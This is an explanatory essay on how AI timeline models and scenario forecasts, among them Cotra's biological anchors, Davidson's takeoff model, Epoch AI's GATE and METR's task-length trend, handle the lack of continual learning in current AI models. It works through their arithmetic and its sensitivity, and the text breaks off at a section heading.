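# How AI timeline models and scenario forecasts treat the absence of continual learning

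## What continual learning is and how a forecast can handle it

Continual learning, which some sources call online learning, is the ability to improve from experience while in use and to keep the improvement. People do it all the time. The leading AI models of late 2026 do little of it. A company trains a model and releases it, and the work the model then does barely changes it. Some researchers think this gap is the main thing separating today's systems from a general substitute for human workers. Others think engineers can get around it. Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach some advanced level has to take a side, or leave the matter out and hope that its effects average out in the trend.

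AI safety researchers who also surveyed colleagues about continual learning give a working definition with three conditions. The system must undergo lasting updates during use, learn useful things from those updates efficiently, and keep its existing abilities. Efficiency here mostly means sample efficiency, or getting a lot out of each example or attempt. The first condition is close to yes-or-no, while the other two come in degrees, so a system can be a weak or strong continual learner. The academic paper *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* has a similar list but adds that the learner should need little memory and computing power.

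In the first week at a company, a new analyst might misread a client's odd accounting codes and format a report in a way the manager dislikes. Six months later, the analyst knows which of the client's figures to distrust, though nobody wrote most of that down. (The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point with an AI video editor.) A language model that starts each session afresh would have the same knowledge on day 180 as on day one. That may be far more than the analyst will ever have, but the model will misread the accounting codes again unless someone includes the correction in its input.

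As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers set during training, when they release it, so praise or correction in a chat doesn't change them. Freezing the weights helps avoid two problems. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and a model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones.

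### The substitutes

The quickest substitute for continual learning is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its current input without changing its weights. If a user pastes the client's codebook into the session, the model applies it immediately, often after a single example. The adaptation is lost when the session ends. A session that ran for months would be harder to distinguish from continual learning, but current models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material in one input.

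Memory files, which are notes that the model or the software around it writes for later sessions to read, last longer. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes persist, so they meet the first condition, but they may fall short on efficiency. A fact such as "this client reports in thousands" is as useful in a note as in memory, but a sense of which figures look wrong, developed over six months, is harder to write down. Some researchers would reserve the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights, while others count good notes as an early form of it. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about when continual learning will arrive even if they expect much the same technology.

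Periodic retraining, in which developers train the next version of a model on records of use, does change the weights. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom says it would not count as continual learning if Anthropic trained a new model every month on successful sessions from its programming tool, Claude Code. The analyst's case suggests why, since the lesson about the accounting codes would arrive weeks late and mixed in with everyone else's lessons, so the model would probably not learn a quirk of one client.

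### What leading systems did in late 2026

In place of continual learning, AI models mostly took notes, and they were getting better at it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes how the company's Claude models write notes as they work and revise them offline, without changing their weights. In the offline step, which the company calls dreaming, the model uses idle time to reread the logs of past sessions, correct its notes and draw out general rules.

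*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a summary on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the test results. In one test, from the continual-learning benchmark CL-Bench, models had to work out rules from database questions they had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses without checking them. Opus 5 was the first to leave verified rules and warnings for later sessions, and the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained a good deal from their memory. In the video game *Pokémon Red*, the much older Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files and won four badges, and Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are better at nearly everything, so these results do not isolate the effect of memory. In a more telling incident, Claude noted a building's position wrongly and kept making the same mistake until the offline review checked the note against the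 original log and fixed it. The amount of memory that helps is limited, because notes loaded at the start of a session take up room and too many of them make a model worse at following instructions.

Other companies rely on similar files. Agent Skills is an open standard for files that give an AI agent specialised knowledge and procedures. More than 70 agent platforms have adopted it since December 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

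No leading laboratory has announced the release of a model whose weights change as a customer works with it. The closest product is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS), describes how Cursor updates the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

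That is a real case of weights changing through use, and the test before each release guards against forgetting. Its main weakness is that it learns inefficiently. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress, whereas an analyst can learn from a single correction. Each version also stays fixed until the next replaces it, and all users share it, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

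Research prototypes go further. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen but attaches a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan had a 27-billion-parameter model study its own failures on mathematics problems and edit its weights directly. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose by 6.6 points. This was a useful repair, but it was made in an experiment, and nobody has yet shown a product that accumulates such repairs over months of ordinary work.

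### Models, trends, scenarios and medians

A timeline model is a set of equations that links inputs, such as computing power and researchers' labour, to what AI can do. Its parameters are the numbers a forecaster has to fill in. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, states that only some of its values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The group runs the model many times with different values to produce a range of dates. A single parameter can make a large difference. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, points to the one that determines whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle is easier than the last. Changing it could move one of the model's milestones from 2028 to 2049. A factor with no parameter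 cannot change the forecast date, even if it matters in reality.

Trend extrapolation is a simpler method that extends the trend in a measurable quantity without modeling how the AI learns. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, would take a 5,000-fold increase. Six years of growth at that rate gives an increase of about 4,750-fold, so revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

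A scenario is a story with dates, so its writers have to say what the machines can do in a given month and can hardly avoid showing how the machines learn. But any one detail is unlikely to be right. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about AI 2027, its co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal that the story assigns to its AI. Readers can still check a scenario against events, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did with their own in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

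The headline number is usually a median, the date that the forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after. The range around it can be wide. Lifland's forecast at the end of 2025 had a median of mid-2032, but its 10th percentile was mid-2027 and its 90th was 2085. Lifland reached these "all-things-considered" figures by adjusting the model's output, which had a median of late 2030, for what the model leaves out.

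Doubts about continual learning can easily go unnoticed in the late end of such a spread. Suppose a forecaster comes to think there is a 20% chance that the milestone must wait decades for a breakthrough in learning, and changes nothing else. The new median is the old 62.5th percentile, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the original dates cluster tightly, the median may move by only a year or two, while the average date moves a lot.

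### Which milestone

A forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which event it refers to. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, though the two events sound almost alike. According to Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, precise definitions matter more as the event gets closer, because a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

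The Automated Coder (AC) is one of three AI Futures Project milestones that recur throughout the debate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company, if forced to choose, would keep it and let all its human software engineers go. In the model's technical definition, such AIs, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, would be as productive at coding as the company's human coders working without AI. Neither definition requires the AI to learn in a particular way, so AC can arrive with frozen weights if good notes and a large codebase to read are enough to get the work done.

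A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over all AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR must match the best humans in research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The last of these indirectly involves continual learning, since human researchers build up their taste over years of practice. But the definition doesn't specify how the taste is acquired, so a model that acquired it in training would qualify.

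Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Read plainly, that ought to include learning an unfamiliar job. The technical definition is more lenient. It requires that the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Developers could use those months to gather records from each occupation and retrain the system, which could replace much of what a new employee learns at work but would not cover later changes in the job.

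### Four treatments, and how to tell them apart

A forecaster can handle the absence of continual learning in four ways. The quickest way to tell them apart is to suppose that continual learning never arrives and see what happens to the forecast date.

| Treatment | What the forecaster holds | If continual learning never came |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The milestone has to wait for it | The milestone would not come |
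| Arrives on the way | Ordinary progress, or research sped up by AI, will produce it before the milestone | The expected path would break, and the date would probably slip |
| Worked around | Notes, long inputs and frequent retraining will do enough of the job | The date would stand |
| Not represented | Nothing, in either the calculation or the text | The forecast offers no answer |

Forecasters seldom say outright how they treat continual learning, so readers have to look for signs in the forecast. The clearest sign would be a parameter for continual learning that a reader could change to see how far the forecast date moves. A parameter for a related quantity, such as the growth of task length, counts only if the forecaster links it to continual learning.

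A forecast can also make continual learning a requirement through its definition of the milestone. If the milestone is AI that learns a job as readily as a person does, continual learning is required whatever the rest of the method. Whether TED-AI requires it depends on details of its definition, such as the three months of preparation.

Forecasters sometimes consider continual learning only in their final adjustment, after the model has run. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the makers of the AI Futures Model, did this in December 2025. He named continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limits of current methods, then suggested that companies might compensate by managing huge file systems, updating weights regularly and training on new tasks quickly. In such cases the model and the forecaster need separate labels. Kokotajlo's judgement counts as a workaround, even though the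 model's equations have no term for continual learning.

A scenario may include continual learning just by mentioning that the model now updates every day. Such a scenario belongs under "arrives on the way", but readers still have to judge whether later events depend on continual learning, because the mention alone doesn't show that they do.

Forecasts that extend a trend line are harder to classify. Past growth includes the gains from past inventions, so anyone who extends the line is assuming that more inventions will follow, and continual learning could be one of them. Some forecasters argue this, and they belong under "arrives on the way". For those who only extend the line, "not represented" is more accurate, because the same line would fit whether or not models ever learn on the job.

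## Models that forecast AI from computing power

One way to forecast when advanced AI will arrive is to estimate when there will be enough computing power to train it. The best-known of these forecasts are Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, and *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI. Each starts with a guess about how much computation the training would take, projects how fast the available computation will grow, and finds the year when there is enough. Their median dates were about 2050, 2040 and 2034, respectively. Continual learning can change these dates only if it changes the amount of computation the training is assumed to take or the projected growth rate.

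### From a brain to a date

Transformative AI, the "TAI" of Cotra's title, is AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as before. To estimate the training it would need, Cotra begins with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second. Engineers' designs are probably cruder, so Cotra allows the AI ten times as many. A neural network on that scale would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or weights. The training requirement then follows from a formula:

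Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person gets through in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs (1,700 × P^0.8 in one of Cotra's worked cases). H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. H is about a second for predicting the next word, because a trainer can score each guess at once, but it could be years for running a business, because an improvement might take that long to show. H describes training and is different from the "time horizon" of a finished AI, which is the length of the tasks it can complete.

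Cotra applies the formula to a model that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Each example lasts an hour, or 3,600 seconds. With 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, training the model would take about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

For transformative AI, Cotra considers three ranges of horizon length and three other biological comparisons, or anchors.

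| Anchor | Median requirement, in FLOP | Weight | What it assumes about learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | Training is nearly as efficient as a child's learning, or a small model is enough |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | Feedback within seconds or minutes is enough |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | The model must acquire an ability such as efficient learning, but with few parameters to train |
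| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Feedback after hours or days is enough |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | The model must learn how to learn, with feedback after months or years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | The same, at the cost of rerunning natural selection |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. To get a date, Cotra projects how much developers will spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how much algorithmic progress will reduce the computation required. If training would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the projected date is 2050.

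Davidson kept Cotra's requirement and added a feedback loop. At each step, the Full Takeoff Model multiplies spending, computation per dollar and software quality to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then converts that into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the central case, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and 10³⁶ for all of them. Automating those tasks speeds up chip design, software research and economic growth, which makes the next training run larger. Open Philanthropy gives a median of 2043 across 10,000 simulations. Davidson's central case gives 2044. If an AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer, the date is about five years earlier, close to the usually quoted 2040.

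*GATE* puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy, in which an imaginary planner decides how much to invest in AI. It also lets computation spent on running a model substitute for computation spent on training, within limits. In one example, running a model with a hundred times more computation has the same effect as training it with ten times more. Epoch AI took *GATE*'s requirement of about 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra's work. The three forecasts therefore share their most important guess, so their agreement on it is not independent evidence.

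### How learning enters Cotra's estimate

Cotra thinks that a single transformative model would probably have to "learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human". An AI that could replace almost any worker would have to learn on the job, and an automated scientist would have to master a new field with little help. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, is far less efficient than human learning. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading, and the game-playing system AlphaStar was trained on 400,000 years' worth of StarCraft.

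Cotra doubted that researchers would soon design an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. She thought meta-learning was more likely, in which ordinary training produces a model that learns in its own, better way. Evolution seems to have improved animals' learning over generations that lasted months or years, so the training might need horizons that long. Human-like learning therefore appears in the formula as a large horizon length, H. The computing requirement is ten million times larger for the long-horizon anchor than for the short-horizon anchor.

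The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP a brain performs between birth and age 32, which Cotra multiplies by about a thousand. For that to be enough to train a brain-sized model, the training method would have to be far more efficient than today's. Such a method could presumably keep training the model after release, so continual learning might then be close. Cotra gives this anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because companies could already have afforded such a training run and would have profited enormously from it.

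In the main argument, Cotra therefore treats human-like learning as something the trained model must have, so "required" is the closest of the four labels. But Cotra expects training to produce this ability without a separate invention, and also describes ways to manage without it. Human feedback could substitute for long-term results, or people could compensate for what the model does badly. If models never learned efficiently, the anchors that depend on efficient learning (genome, long horizon and evolution, with 35% of the weight) would fail, but the short-horizon path could still work. The argument is also mostly about efficiency. A model trained on year-long episodes would have to retain what it learned in the first month, but it might do so within one enormous input, without changing its weights.

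### Where a missing ability could hide

The later models have no H to adjust. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential kind of learning could instead raise the total training requirement, which makes the forecast date later. They could also widen the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate 100%. A wider gap would make sense if current methods can handle the first fifth of cognitive work but the rest requires learning from experience on the job. Davidson's best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, and Open Philanthropy puts it above 100,000 if only the later tasks need long-horizon training.

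If the total requirement stays the same, widening the gap makes full automation come earlier, because AI reaches the 20% mark sooner and starts speeding up research. Widening the gap to represent the lack of continual learning, and changing nothing else, would therefore move the date earlier when it should move later.

Davidson's software term counts every algorithmic advance as a reduction in the computation needed, so a breakthrough in continual learning would look like any other gain in efficiency. Davidson also assumes that developers will reach full automation by improving and scaling current methods, without a new paradigm. Under that assumption, which covers every ability AI might lack, continual learning "arrives on the way" if the last tasks need it.

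In *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that online learning blurs the distinction between training a model and using it, but keeps the distinction for economic reasons. Training is a one-off cost that produces weights anyone can copy, while each use adds a further cost. If an AI learned separately at each company, part of the training cost would recur with each customer. GATE has no term for this recurring cost, so continual learning is "not represented".

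### What a tenfold larger requirement costs

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a compute requirement ten times larger delays the forecast date by 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year and that actual growth has been 10.7-fold. A tenfold larger requirement delays the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by just under one year at the faster rate.

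Lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month multiplies the computing requirement by about 100,000. By the same arithmetic, that adds nine years at the slower growth rate and five at the faster one.

These delays are probably too short if the requirement rises a lot, because growth in spending has to slow eventually and the last factors of ten would take longest to reach. In Open Philanthropy's comparison, raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP moves Cotra's date from 2050 to 2062, or four years for each factor of ten. Davidson's date moves only from 2044 to 2050, partly because AI is helping with research by then and partly because the comparison also widens the gap.

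### What newer inputs give

Most of the error in the growth rate came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces Cotra's 30% figure mainly to one paper on image classification, where researchers had already made the easy gains. It also reports that when John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave a date of around 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, places the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s.

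Faster growth alone moved Crox's forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cut assumes that progress on the first tasks shows how much compute the last ones will need. If AI can do the first few percent without continual learning but needs it for the rest, early progress is weak evidence of how much compute full automation will need.

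### A forecast that names no ability

Davidson had earlier tried a method called semi-informative priors, which needs no estimate of computation. It treats attempts to invent human-level AI as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far, and estimates the chance that the next ones will succeed. If a forecaster starts in 1956, when the field got its name, and gives the first year a 1 in 300 chance, then after 64 years of failure the chance for the next year has fallen to 1 in 364. The chance of success within the next 16 years is about 4%. Davidson also counted trials by researchers' effort and by computation. Both have grown quickly, so recent years count for more.

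This method tends to give later dates. A participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls its median as significantly later than the roughly 30 years given by biological anchors. Continual learning is "not represented" in the method, and neither is any other ability. The method does leave room for an undiscovered idea, since a successful trial might consist of finding one. But it counts the years since 2020 only as a few more years without success, even though AI has improved enormously in that time.

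### Whether scale can supply what is missing

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes the general case for compute-based forecasting. It argues that AI becomes more capable because of more computation, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they allow more scaling. Cotra applied a similar idea to learning. Models in 2020, which Cotra's framework ranked somewhere between a bee and a mouse, were poor at picking up new skills. Cotra thought they might just be too small and trained on horizons that were too short.

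Events since then support this in part. At 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute has risen more than a millionfold in six years. Scale has improved the substitutes for continual learning: models now adapt well to material in their input, and the newer ones keep much better notes. The largest training runs probably passed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the computation required for Cotra's video-game learner, around 2024, but developers used it mainly on text and code, so this was not a direct test. However large the training run, a model whose weights are frozen at release can't learn by updating them, so continual learning of that kind would require developers to change their procedure.

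The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach on the grounds that a new paradigm might matter more than computation. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and a trend in engine power would not have explained why. The strictest form of the objection, that no amount of computation can replace an undiscovered method, is probably wrong. Evolution produced human learning without understanding it, so a large enough search should be able to do it again. But Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for such a search was almost twenty factors of ten beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. The objection is therefore much stronger if it is limited to affordable amounts of computation.

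Needing a new paradigm doesn't necessarily imply later dates. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find one well before the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, none had appeared by early 2026 and progress had stayed fairly smooth. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate with Cotra and Kokotajlo, the researcher Ege Erdil gave compute-based models a lot of weight but argued that they probably miss important considerations.

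Readers who share that doubt can raise the 10% probability that Cotra set aside for the case where no anchor is enough. Cotra considered 25% defensible and could not see how anyone would justify 50%. If the forecast assigns no date to that case, raising its probability from 10% to 25% moves the median from the 56th to the 67th percentile of the dates that the anchors produce.

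## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can finish

METR starts from what released models can already do, whereas compute-based forecasts have to guess how much training advanced AI will need. METR gives the models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take, and tracks how the length they can handle grows. In 2019 the best model could handle tasks that take a person about two seconds. By November 2026 the length was about a working week and doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, AI would complete month-long tasks in mid-2027 and year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028.

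This calculation makes no assumption about continual learning. That may not matter, since the trend already includes whatever models have gained from notes and long inputs. But the trend might not hold for work that depends on experience, because the tasks are short compared with the months people spend getting good at a job, and models start each test with no memory of earlier ones.

### How METR builds a time horizon

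The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours. A program scores the results.

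To find the human time for each task, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it, then took the geometric mean of the successful times. The team recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

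p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is usually about five times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% chance on tasks of about three hours and a 20% chance on tasks of about 80 hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

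The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a work-month, which they defined as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

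### How long the horizon is now

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, which has 228 tasks, in January. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, using version 1.0 results for models before 2023 |
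| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of tasks can therefore change the estimated doubling time by about a month, even with the same method.

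The new tasks also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

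METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that horizon would match the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast.

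The doubling time is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With a four-month doubling time, that error would shift a forecast date by about five months.

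### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks so that the instructions contain everything needed, which makes them fair to both people and AI. The people it times are usually new to the code. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best understood as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Each AI attempt is independent, so a model can't use what it learned in an earlier one. An analyst tested under these rules would always work as if in their first week at the company, without having learned a client's unusual accounting codes on the job.

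Kwa and colleagues measured how much familiarity with a project can speed up work on it. They took a small set of changes that METR had needed to make to its own software, and timed both contractors and the people who regularly maintain the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

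If that ratio held generally, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing work that takes a maintainer between about 50 minutes and three hours. To have the same chance on work that takes a maintainer 16 hours, it would need a horizon 5 to 18 times longer, which is 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings. That would take about 9 to 17 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 16 to 29 months if it doubled every seven.

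These delays are only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from a few tasks at one organisation and probably shrinks as tasks get longer. A contractor has to get to know the code whether the job is large or small, so this takes up a larger share of the time on short jobs. Results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source projects, are consistent with this. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days when measured against those times, compared with 143 days for METR's tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may understate how long contractors would need, especially on the easier problems. Testing AI against experienced staff might therefore give a shorter horizon that grows faster.

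Continual learning might close only part of the gap between contractors and maintainers. Some of what maintainers know could go into a document that an AI reads before it starts, and some of the gap may be due to skill. But even a large improvement in continual learning would hardly change scores on METR's standard test if the benefit came from remembering earlier jobs. The horizon can also rise because models reason better or know more, without any lasting learning, so it is weak evidence of whether continual learning is coming.

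### Why long tasks may already test learning

Some learning does happen within a task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. A model can finish such a task only if it learns from its own attempts.

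The need for this kind of learning should grow with the length of the task. Someone on a 2,000-hour project in an unfamiliar field might spend the first few hundred hours learning how things work. An AI would have to learn the same things to produce the same result, unless it already knew them. On this view, forecasters don't need to add continual learning to the forecast, because an AI with a one-year horizon would have either acquired the ability or found a good enough substitute.

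Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and found that 12 failed mainly because the model kept repeating actions that hadn't worked, compared with only two of 32 failures by the later model o1. The samples are small, but they suggest that part of the rise in the horizon came from models getting better at learning from mistakes during a task.

Most of this is in-context learning, which doesn't count as continual learning, but the distinction would matter less for a system that could keep learning through a year-long project. A forecaster who accepts this argument treats continual learning as "arrives on the way" or "worked around", while one who only extrapolates the trend in task length leaves it "not represented".

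One weakness in this argument is that AI can sometimes rely on what it already knows instead of learning. METR says models are fast partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. A task might take a person 30 hours because they have to learn a programming library that the model already knows from training. The model's success would then show little about its ability to learn. But no amount of general training would have taught the model about a particular client or a company's private code.

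### Where the trend could bend

Many jobs take months to learn because people pick up the relevant facts gradually, from mistakes, colleagues and changes in the work. If tasks beyond a certain length depend on that kind of experience, the time horizon of models that start each task afresh could keep doubling until it reaches a few weeks and then grow more slowly. Milestones beyond that point would then require continual learning.

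AI already does much worse at real work than its horizon might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would imply.

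In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

These results show that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean AI can do a job of the same length, but they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of continual learning. Real work is often vaguer than a benchmark task and harder to score, and some of it may be impossible with the information given. Designing a good test takes judgement, which a model might lack even if it remembered everything it had done. Naam also had to estimate the METR-based horizons from an index of other benchmarks.

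There is also some evidence against a bend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved on them about as quickly as on the others. If messiness alone were going to stop the trend, progress on those tasks should have been slower. But even the messiest of these tasks took a person only hours or days, so the comparison can't show what happens when a job depends on months of experience.

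The trend has now continued from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take about a week, so it is reasonable to expect another doubling or two. Extending it to tasks that take a year is much less certain, because learning on the job matters more over that range and the tests have barely reached it.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

The number of doublings between two task lengths is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A work-month of 167 hours is log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4, doublings from 16 hours, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings from it.

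| Growth from 16 hours | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| To a work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

If the best models reached 16-hour tasks in May 2026, when METR's warning appeared, then at the faster rate they would reach tasks of a work-month in mid-2027 and a work-year in autumn 2028. At the slower rate, they would reach these lengths in spring 2028 and mid-2030. Assuming instead that they reach 40-hour tasks in November 2026 changes these dates by about three months at most.

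These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon stays one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, 80% success comes 2.3 doublings later, or about 9 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

Suppose instead that the horizon doubles every four months until it reaches a work-month, then every seven months because experience starts to matter for longer tasks. Growth from 16 hours to a work-year would take 39 months, compared with 28 if the doubling time stayed at four months. If progress stopped at a work-month until researchers solved continual learning, the trend would give no way to estimate the delay.

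The dates also do not show which horizon matters, so the AI Futures Model, for example, needs a separate assumption about the horizon required for an Automated Coder.

### The shape of the curve

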